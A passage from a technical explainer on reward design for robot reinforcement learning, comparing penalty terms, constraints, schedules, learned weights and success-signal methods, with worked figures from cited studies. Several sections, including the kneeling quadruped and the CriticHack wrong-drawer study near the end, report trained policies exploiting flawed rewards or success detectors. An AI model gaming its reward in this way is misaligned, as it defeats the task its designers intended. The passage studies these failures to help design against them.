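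HEPO compares $\pi$ with the current $\pi_H$, so the score to beat also changes during training. The policy $\pi_H$ starts out as poor as any untrained policy and makes only half of the attempts in each round. A run can therefore satisfy the constraint and still end with a lower score than PPO would have reached by training on $h$ with the full budget. The benchmark comparison accounted for this, because its heuristic-only runs were separate PPO runs.

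The heuristic also stays in the objective after $\pi$ meets the constraint. Once $\pi$ is ahead, $\alpha$ falls back towards 0, so $r$ and $h$ approach equal weight even where they conflict. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that HEPO is not guaranteed to converge to the optimal policy, and leave that to future work. The other limitation they name is that HEPO has to hold two policies in memory at once, which is easy with a robot's small networks but could be prohibitive with large language models.

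### What the task objective leaves out

HEPO requires measuring $J$ throughout training. In a simulator, it is easy to check at every step whether the drawer is open, but a physical robot needs a sensor or a judge to do this. For a task like "walk naturally", there may be no usable formula for $r$. HEPO also uses $J$ as the final measure of performance, so any mistake in $J$ carries over into the floor.

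For example, the task reward for the quadruped Anymal is minus the squared error in velocity, so it is never positive, and an attempt ends when the robot's body or a knee touches the ground. Suppose one robot walks with a steady error of 0.3 m/s. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the turning error left out, it scores about $-9$. Another robot stands still for 20 steps and then drops to its knees, which ends the attempt and stops the penalties. If the commands are spread evenly between $-1$ and 1 m/s along one axis, it scores about $-6$. Since $J$ is the total over an attempt, the second robot has done better. If the walking policy is $\pi_H$, the policy that drops to its knees satisfies the constraint.

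These figures come from the reward code, not a training run, and HEPO might never learn this behaviour. The heuristic reward would help prevent it, because its floor at zero removes any gain from ending an attempt early. Raising $\alpha$ would weaken this protection against a flaw in the task reward.

The same thing happens to requirements engineers have written into $h$, such as Ant's energy cost. Because Ant's $h$ also contains $r$, HEPO's combined reward gives progress a weight of $2 + \alpha$ but leaves the energy cost's weight unchanged. When $\alpha$ is 3, energy's weight relative to progress is a fifth of what it is in heuristic-only training. The multiplier $\alpha$ rises whenever $\pi$ trails on distance travelled, regardless of how much power the robot draws. An engineer who cares about power would have to include it in $r$ or set a separate limit on it.

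## Replacing penalty terms with constraints, conditions and schedules

An engineer who wants a robot to use little power, or to keep its feet from slipping, can penalise all power use or slippage, or can set a limit and accept any policy that stays within it. Choosing a penalty weight means deciding how much progress to give up for less slippage, which is hard to guess before training. A limit of 0.2 metres per second is easier to set because it is a speed the engineer can measure.

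With limits, the training problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_k(\pi) \le d_k \;\text{ for every } k$$

where $C_k$ is a cost such as average slip and $d_k$ is its limit. A common way to solve it gives each limit a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda_k$, like the one HEPO uses for its floor under $J$.

### A penalty and a limit on three robots

Suppose a walking robot can go faster if its feet slip more. Its progress per step is $2s - s^2$, where $s$ is its average slip, between 0 and 1 metres per second. A slip penalty with weight $w$ changes the total reward to $2s - s^2 - ws$, which is highest at $s = 1 - w/2$. Increasing $w$ therefore reduces both slip and progress, until the robot stands still at $w = 2$. To get a slip of 0.2, the engineer needs a weight of 1.6, but can calculate that only by knowing how progress depends on slip.

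We can apply the same penalty, and a limit of 0.2, to two other robots. One is heavier and makes half as much progress for the same slip. The other has rubber feet and makes progress of $1 - 5(0.15 - s)^2$, so it makes the most progress at a slip of $s = 0.15$.

| Robot | With a penalty weight of 1.6 | With a limit of 0.2 | Multiplier at the limit's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Slip 0.2, progress 0.36 | Slip 0.2, progress 0.36 | 1.6 |
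| Heavier | Slip 0, progress 0 | Slip 0.2, progress 0.18 | 0.8 |
| Rubber feet | Slip 0, progress 0.89 | Slip 0.15, progress 1.00 | 0 |

The penalty that suited the original robot makes the heavier one stop moving altogether. It also reduces the rubber-footed robot's progress by 11 per cent to remove slip that was already acceptable. The limit does not affect the rubber-footed robot, because its best gait is already within it.

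However, a limit does not reward the robot for doing better than required. It therefore suits motor torque, which has a rated maximum, better than energy use, where less is nearly always better. A badly chosen limit also distorts the task. The original robot could make progress of 1.00 with a slip of 1, so a needlessly strict slip limit of 0.2 would reduce its speed by almost two thirds.

### Searching for penalty weights

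In practice an engineer has to find several weights at once. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) tested how hard this is with a video-game character that had to walk to a goal. It also had to look at a marker 90 per cent of the time, stay off lava 99 per cent of the time and avoid running out of energy 99 per cent of the time. They tried every combination of seven weights for each penalty, ranging from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward.

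With the marker requirement alone, the character complied at all seven weights and also navigated well at many of them. With the lava requirement added, it satisfied both requirements and still navigated well at only two of 49 weight combinations. With all three requirements, it did so at none of the 343 combinations. Adding lava caused the drop because the lava lay in the character's way. The character walked through it at low weights and was distracted from the goal at high ones.

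A finer grid might have found a combination that worked, but doubling the number of values for each of three weights would take eight times as many runs. The result also comes from only one game, and the researchers who reported it were arguing for an alternative.

Roy and colleagues instead set direct limits on the percentage of time the character may spend on each forbidden behaviour. Each cost is 1 on a step where the character does the forbidden thing and 0 otherwise, so its average is the share of time spent doing it. This worked when they imposed one limit at a time. When they imposed five at once, the character obeyed them all but failed completely to reach the goal. Small changes to this safe behaviour broke a limit before they brought any success.

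Roy's dissertation, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), includes this study and treats such trade-offs as part of a wider problem of specifying rewards. The remedy in this case was to add another limit, which required the character to reach its goal in at least 99 per cent of attempts. While the character fell short of that rate, the multiplier for this limit also raised the weight on the dense reward for approaching the goal. The character then learned to satisfy all the limits and navigate successfully.

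The designer also has to choose limits that some policy can meet. As a test, Roy and colleagues required the character never to touch the ground. The multiplier kept growing, and learning collapsed. They prevented this by rescaling the multipliers so that their sum plus the weight on the main reward is always 1. This keeps training stable, but an impossible limit can still take most of the weight from the task.

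### Limits for legged robots

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, applied the idea to seven legged robots weighing 11 to 135 kg. Their reward has only three terms, for following velocity commands, using little torque and moving smoothly. They set the remaining requirements as eleven limits. Some restrict how often something happens, such as a body part other than a foot touching the ground, and others restrict an average, such as the speed of the feet while they touch the ground. They chose an average for slippage because a foot can't always stay perfectly still on a slippery floor.

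Their algorithm replaces multipliers with a logarithmic barrier:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) + \frac{1}{t}\sum_k \log\big(d_k - C_k(\pi)\big)$$

The logarithm falls steeply as a cost $C_k$ approaches its limit $d_k$. Near any policy, the barrier acts like a penalty with weight $1/\big(t\,(d_k - C_k)\big)$, so halving the remaining margin doubles the weight. An untrained robot breaks many limits, which makes those margins negative and their logarithms undefined. The algorithm therefore starts each limit slightly above the robot's current cost and tightens it as the robot improves.

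Unlike the ideal limit in the example, a barrier still pushes the robot slightly after it complies. With a slip limit of 0.2 m/s, the feet of Raibo, one of the quadrupeds, slipped at 0.15 m/s. Making $t$ ten times smaller reduced slip to 0.07 m/s, but the robot earned less task reward. When $t$ was ten times larger, slip reached the limit and unwanted body motion exceeded its own limit. Someone still had to find the one setting that worked for all seven robots.

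The extra push may also be useful. Kim and colleagues compared the barrier with a method that ignores a cost once the robot meets its limit. That method produced policies that operated right at the limits and sometimes broke them, and it earned slightly less reward.

#### Nine training runs against three

To compare the work involved, Kim and colleagues started with a simulated robot rewarded for speed and low torque. It hit itself or the ground with its body, slipped a lot and did not trot. They fixed these faults one at a time, using penalties in one version and limits in the other.

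| Version | Training runs after the first | Velocity reward | Body contact | Foot slip (m/s) | Gait error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rewards only | 0 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| With three penalties | 9 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| With three limits | 3 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The penalty on body contact worked only after its weight was raised from 1 to 100 and then to 10,000. A weight of 10,000 on the slip penalty cut the velocity reward from 0.96 to 0.78, so that weight was returned to 1,000. Adding a gait penalty then increased slip again, from 0.09 to 0.12 m/s. When constraints were used instead of penalties, each limit worked at the first value tried.

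This sequence illustrates the engineering process but does not measure it. The same researchers chose every weight and limit, and someone who guessed the weights well could also have finished in three runs. A proper test would give the same task to many engineers. But the sequence shows why penalties take longer to tune, since each new one can upset the balance among the earlier ones.

Limits also carried over to another robot better than reward terms did. Kim and colleagues tuned a conventional reward with twelve terms for Raibo, then used it on a simulated Anymal C, which is twice as heavy, changing only an adjustment for mass. The Anymal C followed commands poorly because the reward terms now had different sizes. The version with limits did about as well on both robots.

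On Raibo, however, the controller trained with the conventional reward tracked commands better, with an error of 0.36 compared with 0.50 for the version with limits. The difference came from the shape of the tracking reward. When Kim and colleagues gave the version with limits the same exponential tracking reward and retuned its weights, its error fell to 0.37. The remaining rewards therefore still need to be designed well when requirements are moved into limits.

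#### What an average can hide

Some of the eleven limits come from motor specifications, but Kim and colleagues set the limits on slip and unwanted body motion after looking at training logs. So the method still requires some trial and error, though to choose speed limits rather than weights.

The choice of what to average also matters. A limit of 0.2 m/s on average slip allows a foot to slide at 2 m/s on one step in ten if it stands still on the others. The joint-limit cost is averaged over twelve joints, so each joint outside its range adds 1/12. A limit of 0.025 would therefore allow one joint to be out of range on 30 per cent of steps if the other eleven never were, which could still wear out that joint's motor.

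During 25 minutes of outdoor walking, the real Raibo had costs of 0.007 for joint position, 0.001 for joint speed and 0.002 for torque, all well below 0.025. These are the limits that can be checked directly from the robot's sensor readings.

### Cutting off future reward

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, whose title stands for "Constraints as Terminations", use a simpler method that needs neither multipliers nor extra critics. When the robot exceeds a limit, it loses a fraction of all the reward it could still earn. At every step, training does the following:

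1. For each limit $i$, measure the excess $c_i^+$, which is 0 if the robot complies.
2. Divide it by $c_i^{\max}$, a running average of the largest excess in each recent batch, and cap the result at 1.
3. Multiply by $p_i^{\max}$, the highest termination probability that the designer allows for this limit.
4. Take the largest result over all limits as the termination probability $\delta$.
5. Multiply the current reward and all later rewards in the attempt by $1-\delta$.

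For example, the torque limit is 3 newton-metres. Suppose a joint uses 3.5, the running average of the largest excess is 2, and $p^{\max}$ is 0.25. Then $\delta = 0.25 \times 0.5/2 = 0.0625$, and the robot keeps 93.75 per cent of its remaining reward. If the same excess occurs at all 50 steps in a second, the robot keeps only 4 per cent. The simulated robot keeps walking after a violation, so it can learn to recover.

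The running average $c^{\max}$ falls as the worst violations shrink, so the same excess gives a larger $\delta$. If $c^{\max}$ falls to 0.5, an excess of 0.5 gives $\delta = 0.25$. The rule therefore becomes stricter as the robot improves, without the engineer adjusting it.

Violations still have an implicit weight. Each one reduces the expected reward by $\delta$ times the reward at stake, so if the robot expects another 100 points, the first violation above loses it 6.25. Adding a constant to the reward at every step increases that loss. The rewards must also be non-negative, because a robot that expects to lose points benefits from cutting off those future losses, like the quadruped that drops to its knees.

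Chane-Sane and colleagues set $p^{\max}$ to 1 for collisions of the knees or body and for excessive foot forces. For the other limits, they raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. When they set it to 1 for all limits, the robot learned nothing, since an untrained robot is always breaking some limit. In simulation on flat ground, the robot trained with their method earned an average reward of 683 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time. With their own version of an existing constrained method, it earned 593 and exceeded the limit 8 per cent of the time. These figures are averages over four training runs.

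### Dropping the reward function

In *Constraints as Rewards* (2025), Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues go further and set the reward to zero. The whole task consists of limits, and training maximises

$$\sum_m \lambda_m\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t g_m(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where the expected total of $g_m$ is at least 0 when the robot meets limit $m$. This looks like an ordinary weighted reward, but the multipliers $\lambda_m$ replace the weights and adjust themselves.

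Tachyon 3, a Sony robot with six telescopic legs, had to stand up from arbitrary positions and end with every hip within 0.001 radians and every knee within 0.001 metres of a target. It also had to finish level, without falling, hitting the floor with its body or swinging a leg faster than 2 radians per second. The pose limits apply only at the last step. A reward for being near the pose at every step would also influence how the robot gets there, which Ishihara and colleagues wanted to leave open.

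In simulation, the robot stood up with this constrained method, but not with any of five hand-written rewards that each combined a pose term with a penalty for falling. For this comparison, the method used only the limits on final pose and falling. Ishihara and colleagues do not claim that no reward could work, and five failures are modest evidence of that, since an engineer would normally keep revising the reward.

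The learning algorithm also mattered. The team's own algorithm and a variant of soft actor-critic learned the task, while PPO with multipliers and the termination method of Chane-Sane and colleagues failed. Termination probably works poorly for a limit that applies only at the last step, because hardly any future reward is left to cut off.

Leaving out a limit had the same effect as leaving out a penalty. Without the limit on leg speed, a leg reached 8.9 radians per second in simulation. Adding the limit reduced the maximum to 1.1. Even with all five kinds of limit, the body touched the floor 0.6 per cent of the time, although the stated limit was zero.

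A very tight limit acts much like a penalty. A robot can hardly hit every target within a thousandth of a radian, and the multipliers on pose kept rising during training, so training kept pushing the robot to improve its pose. With a tolerance of 0.1 radians, that pressure would have stopped once the robot was within range. Ishihara and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not suit tasks with no natural stopping point, such as walking as fast as possible.

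The real Tachyon 3 stood up from all 19 positions tested, including nine with its knees extended. The researchers did not try a policy trained on penalties or hand-written rewards on the real robot, and neither did Kim and colleagues in their main comparison. For all three methods, the direct evidence that limits beat penalties comes from simulation. The hardware trials show that policies trained with limits can work on real machines.

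### Terms that a robot has to earn

A condition can also stop a secondary term from competing with the task. The helicopter rewards described earlier multiply the bonuses for level flight by closeness to the target. Suppose a single bonus is worth up to 1, and one helicopter hovers perfectly level at a distance of 2 while another reaches the target but tilts too much to earn the bonus.

| Behaviour | Task reward | Bonus added | Bonus multiplied by the task reward |
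|---|---|---|---|
| Level, far from the target | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Tilted, at the target | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Adding the bonus makes the wrong behaviour score higher. Multiplying it restores the order in this case, and it limits the harm in general. If the task reward is never negative and the bonus is always between 0 and $b$, then every policy satisfies

$$J(\pi) \le H(\pi) \le (1+b)\,J(\pi)$$

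A policy that maximises $H$ has at least as high an $H$ as the best policy for the task, so its $J$ is at least $1/(1+b)$ of the highest possible. With $b = 1$, such a policy loses at most half of the highest possible task score, a limit that an added bonus does not guarantee.

Multiplying a term by the task reward only works if the robot already earns some task reward. The cabinet's task reward is zero until the drawer opens, so multiplying the distance term by it would remove the guidance when the arm needs it. For learning aids, engineers instead use conditions that are met earlier in the task, such as rewarding alignment only once the gripper holds a cube.

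The designer then has to decide what counts as reaching that stage. The cabinet code checks that the fingers are around the handle but not that they grip it, so an arm can pass this gate without being able to pull. A gate can also favor staying in one stage over moving to the next. If the reward is 3 per step for holding an aligned cube and 2 for a finished stack, the arm gets the most reward by never letting go.

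Chane-Sane and colleagues used a condition to decide where limits on style apply. On flat ground, their robot has to keep its body level and its hips close to a normal angle. On rough ground, these limits switch off. On a real four-legged robot called Solo-12, they tested stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body, with 160 attempts for each version:

| Version | Success on the real robot | Time above the torque limit |
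|---|---|---|
| Style limits everywhere | 34.4% | 3.7% |
| Style limits on flat ground only | 79.4% | 0.5% |
| Same, with command tracking also a limit | 90.6% | 1.7% |

The robot has to tilt its body to climb the platform, but the style limits forbid this. It succeeded there in only 17.5 per cent of attempts when the limits were always on, against 77.5 per cent when they applied conditionally. The constraint itself distorted the task, and adjusting the other rewards would not have made a level body suitable for climbing.

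Turning the tracking reward into a constraint helped mainly on stairs that the robot had to climb sideways, where it had often stood still. Success there rose from 42.5 to 85 per cent, but the robot spent more time above its torque limit. Chane-Sane and colleagues suspect that it became more likely to attempt unsafe movements to follow its commands.

The threshold between flat and rough ground can also be set badly. If it is too low, small bumps switch off the style limits. A robot that could choose its own route would also have a reason to prefer rough ground, although Solo-12 had to follow velocity commands.

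### Fading terms in and out

Schedules change a term's influence during training. They should usually weaken learning aids and strengthen requirements. A distance reward is useful at the beginning and should be gone by the end, while a torque limit may start loose but has to apply in full to the finished policy. Chane-Sane and colleagues strengthen requirements in this way by raising the termination probability, and Bohlinger and Peters do so by raising their penalties.

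A simple schedule for a learning aid is to train on $r + k\,h$ and lower $k$ from 1 to 0. At the end, only the task reward $r$ counts, so the heuristic $h$ no longer changes which policy scores best. The robot may still not find that policy. If the arm is still hovering at the drawer handle when $k$ reaches zero, and has never opened the drawer, PPO has no reward left to learn from and the arm may keep hovering.

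If the schedule is too slow, the arm spends most of its training on a distorted reward and has little time left to correct its habits. The right timing depends on when the arm first opens the drawer reliably, which varies between tasks and even between runs. Engineers can tie $k$ to the measured success rate instead of training time, but the schedule then depends on that measurement. As with Bora's leg-lifting robot, a schedule tied to an average error can advance while the robot is still failing.

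Some schedules change the robot's starting position and leave the reward unchanged. Ishihara and colleagues began training with Tachyon 3 nearly upright, then gradually started it further from upright. This let the robot reach the final pose early in training without a reward for intermediate poses. The method requires a simulator that can place the robot near the final pose, and a sequence of starting positions that get harder in small steps.

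### Learning the weight from the task reward

Bilevel methods replace the schedule with a second optimisation. An inner loop trains the policy on $r + z\,h$, and an outer loop adjusts the weight $z$ to raise the task objective:

$$\max_z\; J(\pi_z) \quad \text{where } \pi_z \text{ maximises } J + zH$$

Hu and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2020, and Dhawal Gupta and colleagues another in 2023. Running the inner loop to the end for every value of $z$ would be far too expensive, but a single policy update shows how a cheaper approximation can work. If $\theta$ are the policy's parameters and $\eta$ is the step size, the update is

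$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\,\big(\nabla J(\theta) + z\,\nabla H(\theta)\big)$$

and the effect of $z$ on the new task score is

$$\frac{dJ(\theta')}{dz} = \eta\;\nabla J(\theta') \cdot \nabla H(\theta)$$

The weight therefore rises when following the heuristic also improves task performance, and falls when the two conflict. If the task gradient is $(1, 0)$, a heuristic gradient of $(0.6, 0.8)$ gives a dot product of 0.6 and $z$ goes up, while a heuristic gradient of $(-0.6, 0.8)$ gives $-0.6$ and $z$ goes down. A method can also learn a separate weight for each state, so that the weight on a distance term is large far from the handle and shrinks near it.

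This adjustment depends on a usable task gradient. Before the cabinet arm has opened the drawer, $\nabla J$ is zero or mostly noise, so the outer loop can't use it to separate good heuristics from bad ones. Whether the arm ever reaches the handle then depends on the designer's initial value of $z$. The outer loop also evaluates a heuristic over only one update, so it could reduce the weight of a term that would have helped later. For example, an arm that has to back away from the handle to turn its gripper may lose task score at first.

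The designer also has to decide which reward terms the outer loop can adjust. If saving energy slows the robot down, an outer loop that can adjust the energy penalty will reduce the penalty's weight to zero, or make it negative if the method allows that. The designer therefore has to keep such a penalty out of the learned weights.

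## Training from a success signal without heuristic rewards

A method that learns reward weights from the task reward learns little until the arm has opened the drawer. If the arm can already open it occasionally, training may not need a heuristic. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) take roughly this view in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. They find reward shaping slow to design, specific to each task and sometimes not feasible, so they reward their robots almost entirely for finishing the task.

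A policy's starting point matters because rare successes give a noisy signal. If a robot already succeeds one time in five, 100 attempts are enough to measure its success rate with a relative error of about 22 per cent. Task-only training did poorly on the benchmarks of Lee and colleagues, but every policy in them started with more or less random movements.

### Turning failures into successes

In 2017 Andrychowicz and colleagues proposed hindsight experience replay, a way to get successes out of failed attempts. It applies to policies that receive their goal as an input. Suppose the goal is to push a puck 50 centimetres and the puck stops at 30. The same movements would have succeeded if the goal had been 30 centimetres, so the algorithm stores the attempt a second time with that goal and recalculates the rewards. The robot starts to collect rewards as soon as it moves the puck, and gradually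 learns how its movements should depend on the goal.

This requires a program that can check whether any outcome meets any goal, and an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions chosen for another purpose or by another agent.

Relabelling would help little with the cabinet task. Until the arm moves the drawer, every attempt ends with the drawer closed, so relabelling would only train the arm to leave it closed, which teaches it nothing about using the handle. An engineer could use the hand's position as the relabelled goal instead, but that would mean choosing an intermediate target, much like adding a distance term to the reward.

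### Demonstrations and corrections

People can also provide the first successes by demonstrating the task. *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017) reports that policies rewarded only for completing a task succeeded through random exploration on only one task, and that human demonstrations helped them learn from such rewards.

The system of Luo and colleagues, HIL-SERL, adds corrections during training. It works on real robot arms as follows:

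1. An operator steers the arm to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of anything else, which takes around five minutes. A classifier learns to tell them apart from camera images, and its verdict serves as the reward.
2. The operator demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times.
3. The robot practises. Each training batch takes half of its data from the demonstrations and half from the robot's practice.
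4. When the robot gets stuck or is about to fail beyond recovery, the operator takes over briefly with a 3D mouse. The system stores these corrections alongside the demonstrations.

The tasks included pushing a memory card into a computer's motherboard and fitting a timing belt with two arms. Most took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and the belt took 6. Each final policy succeeded in all 100 test attempts, though its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. Policies trained only to imitate people, with at least as much human data, succeeded about half the time on average. They also took longer, 9.6 seconds per task compared with 5.4, because imitation doesn't favour speed the way a discounted reward does.

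On three of the tasks, Luo and colleagues varied the amount of human help:

| Human help | Memory card | Car dashboard | Flipping an object in a pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Full system | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The corrections therefore partly replace a heuristic reward by bringing the robot to useful states. They don't change the reward it receives there, so they don't distort the task in the way a distance term can. But Luo and colleagues advise against long interventions that end in success, because the critic then overestimates how well the policy would do without help.

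Luo and colleagues did not compare their method with training on a hand-written dense reward, so their results show that robots can learn these tasks without one, but not that using one would have been slower. The burden of human help also depends on the robot. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) describes the same method as much more demanding for a hand with 16 joints, because its fingers make stiff, abrupt contacts and every mistake uses up robot time.

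### Starting from a large pretrained policy

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. It learns by imitating large collections of human demonstrations, so it may already succeed occasionally at a new task. The review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) describes several methods that improve such models with success or failure as the reward. In simulation, *SimpleVLA-RL* (2025) started with a model that had been given one demonstration of each task in a set of long tasks, and raised its success rate on them from 17.1 to 91.7 per cent.

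In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) trained real robots at the company Physical Intelligence on four tasks: driving a screw, fastening a zip tie, plugging in a charger, and plugging in an Ethernet cable. They adapted the pretrained model $\pi_{0.6}$ to each task with 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations, then froze it and trained a small network to adjust its actions. The only reward came from a person who judged whether each attempt succeeded.

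Training took 400 to 1,000 attempts per task, or between 15 minutes and 5 hours of robot data, not counting resets. Success at driving the screw rose from 20 to 65 per cent. The model was already fairly reliable at the charger and Ethernet cable tasks, where training made the hardest part about three times as fast.

The hardest part of each task lasted 5 to 20 seconds, which is 250 to 1,000 motor commands. The small network output ten commands at a time, so it had only 25 to 100 decisions to learn from. HIL-SERL and the method of *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) output one command at a time, and both failed to learn the Ethernet task effectively. A success signal can thus be too sparse for a long series of decisions even if it works for a short one.

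The small network did not maximise task reward alone, either. At each decision it maximised

$$Q(s,a) - \beta\,\lVert a - \tilde a\rVert^2$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the critic's estimate of the return after action $a$, and $\tilde a$ is the action that the pretrained model proposed. Suppose the best action is $a^*$ and $Q$ falls by $k\lVert a-a^*\rVert^2$ with distance from it. The network then chooses

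$$a = \frac{k\,a^* + \beta\,\tilde a}{k+\beta}$$

With $\beta = k$, it goes only halfway from the model's action to the best one. A large $\beta$ therefore preserves the pretrained model's mistakes, much as a heavily weighted style term preserves a slow gait. But removing the penalty hurt performance more than any other change Xu and colleagues tried. Their method doesn't need a formula for the task, but someone still has to choose the weight $\beta$.

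### A dense signal from past successes

Even when a robot succeeds regularly, a single reward at the end doesn't show which movements mattered. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, compute a dense reward from the robot's record of successes and failures, without anyone writing a formula for the task:

$$\tilde r_t(s,a) = r(s) + \lambda\;\mathrm{clip}_c\!\left(\log\frac{w_t^+(s,a)}{w_t^-(s,a)}\right)$$

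Here $w_t^+(s,a)$ is the share of successful attempts in which the robot was in state $s$ and took action $a$ at step $t$, and $w_t^-(s,a)$ is the corresponding share of failed attempts. The clip function keeps the logarithm between $-c$ and $c$, and $\lambda$ is a fixed weight.

Suppose a robot has succeeded 5 times and failed 15 times. It reached for the handle at step 30 in four of the successes and three of the failures, or shares of 0.8 and 0.2. The logarithm of their ratio is 1.39, so with $\lambda = 0.05$ the movement gets an extra reward of 0.07. A movement with the opposite shares gets a penalty of 0.07. The robot receives these rewards at step 30, long before the drawer opens.

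A real robot never sees exactly the same camera image twice, so counting doesn't work. Tsao and colleagues instead train a classifier on equal numbers of examples from successes and failures. If its output for a movement is $f$, the ratio is $f/(1-f)$. An output of 0.8 gives a ratio of 4, as in the example. The system adds each new attempt to the successes or the failures and keeps updating the classifier.

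This updating partly protects against hovering. If successful attempts passed through a point beside the handle, a hand that stays there may get extra reward at first. But each attempt that ends in hovering counts as a failure and lowers the ratio at that point, whereas a hand-written distance term would keep giving the same reward.

#### What the theorem guarantees

Tsao and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises $\tilde r$ also maximises the chance of success, whatever attempts the record contains. The proof assumes that attempts have a fixed length and that the same action in the same state always has the same effect.

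The main step is to show that the robot never gains reward by making success impossible, for example by knocking the object off the table. No successful attempt can have passed through a state where success is impossible, so every remaining step gives the minimum reward, $-\lambda c$, for a total of $-\lambda c n$ over $n$ steps. If the robot had kept success possible and then succeeded, it would have received at least $1 - \lambda c n$ over the same steps, because the extra term can't fall below the minimum and success adds 1.

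This guarantee covers only the best policies, so it is weaker than that of potential-based shaping, which preserves the ranking of all policies. The theorem also measures the task by the probability of success within the time limit. A policy that finishes in two seconds therefore counts as no better than one that finishes at the last moment, and the extra reward may favour the slower one.

Chance can break the guarantee. Suppose a quick shove works half of the time and a careful grasp works nine times in ten. If the robot tries each once, and the shove works but the grasp fails, the shove appears only among the successes and the grasp only among the failures. In their simulated kitchen runs, Tsao and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.05$ and a clipping value of 20, so the extra reward was between −1 and 1. Adding only the extra reward for this choice to the success rate gives the shove a value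 of $0.5 + 1 = 1.5$ and the grasp a value of $0.9 - 1 = -0.1$. More attempts at both would correct the error, but the extra reward now discourages the robot from trying the grasp.

#### What the signal gained

Tsao and colleagues first tested the method on 16 simulated kitchen tasks, starting from an imitation policy whose success rates ranged from 1 to 55 per cent. With the new reward, average success in each kitchen rose above 80 per cent, and training was faster than with the success signal alone. On three tasks from another simulator, the new reward raised success to about 90 per cent, while the success signal alone and the rival shaping methods did not improve it. These results come from three training runs per setting.

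They also trained a real WidowX arm to put a toy corn cob in a pot, open a drawer, and cover a knife with a cloth. The starting policy had learned from more than 60,000 recorded trajectories. During training, a person signalled when the arm succeeded. Each experiment took about 1 to 1.5 hours. The arm reached over 80 per cent success on all three tasks. Training on the success signal alone did not improve its performance on the first two. Each reported rate comes from 20 test attempts, so its standard error is about 9 percentage points.

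The method can't distinguish good movements from bad ones until an attempt succeeds. On the kitchen tasks, the system made 20 attempts with the starting policy before training. A policy that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has only an 18 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

Good demonstrations may also make the method unnecessary. When Tsao and colleagues trained policies from scratch with 200 demonstrations, the new reward did much better than the success signal alone but no better than GAIL, an older imitation method that does not use the success signal.

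### When the success detector is wrong

In *RL Token* and in the experiments with the WidowX arm, people judged which attempts had succeeded. Using a classifier takes less human work, but its output is only a substitute for the task reward, so it can distort the task as a heuristic reward does.

Luo and colleagues report that their classifiers generally judge more than 95 per cent of test examples correctly. That may not be accurate enough when the classifier checks every step. Suppose it wrongly accepts 1 per cent of the images from failed attempts, and each attempt produces 100 images. If the errors are independent, 63 per cent of failed attempts earn a reward. Real errors tend to cluster, but training then steers the robot towards the situations where they occur. Luo and colleagues add such false positives to the classifier's training data when necessary. *PAKT* (2026) gives a reward only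 when the classifier's output is above 0.85. *HiL-ResRL* (2026) has people judge success, because the robot or workpiece can block the camera's view of fine industrial work.

*How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) points out that a false success enters the training data as a good example. In its simulations, readings from the robot's joints could expose false successes, but this relied partly on speed differences of about one part in a thousand, which real sensors would miss. In Tsao and colleagues' method, a false success would also reward the movements that led up to it.

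#### Opening the wrong drawer

A robot can exploit a flawed success detector even as its true success rate rises. In *CriticHack* (2026), Jiaxuan Luo, Xu and colleagues trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from the *Robometer* (2026) model, which estimates from video frames the probability that the robot has succeeded. Over five runs, the success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2 per cent, but the share of attempts in which the arm failed and opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points from 14.1 per cent. Training on the simulator's own record of success raised the success rate by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged.

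The model looked reliable beforehand because it scored a random success above a random failure 85 per cent of the time, but this was mainly because most failures hardly moved any drawer. It scored successes above wrong-drawer failures only 54 per cent of the time. Robometer's published training recipe includes a rule for declaring success. On another set of attempts, that rule accepted 89 per cent of wrong-drawer failures and 73 per cent of real successes.

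The *CriticHack* researchers explain the result with a formula for training that penalises departures from the initial policy. If outcome $k$ has an initial frequency $p_k$ and a score $h_k$, its frequency after ideal training is

$$p_k' = \frac{p_k\,e^{h_k/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{h_j/\tau}}$$

where a smaller $\tau$ allows a larger departure. With made-up scores and $\tau = 0.5$, the formula gives:

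| Outcome | Score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 0.6 | 17% | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 0.6 | 14% | 25% |
| Other failure | 0.1 | 69% | 45% |

Both kinds of drawer opening replace low-scoring failures, so the wrong kind becomes more common even though it scores no higher than success.

The effect carried over to a real Franka arm. In 120 attempts per condition, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3 to 24.2 per cent after training on Robometer, but only to 10.0 per cent after training on the simulator's record. *CriticHack* largely removed the problem by altering the images used to score each simulated attempt. The altered images showed every object not named in the instruction in its original place, so an arm that opened the wrong drawer seemed to have moved nothing.

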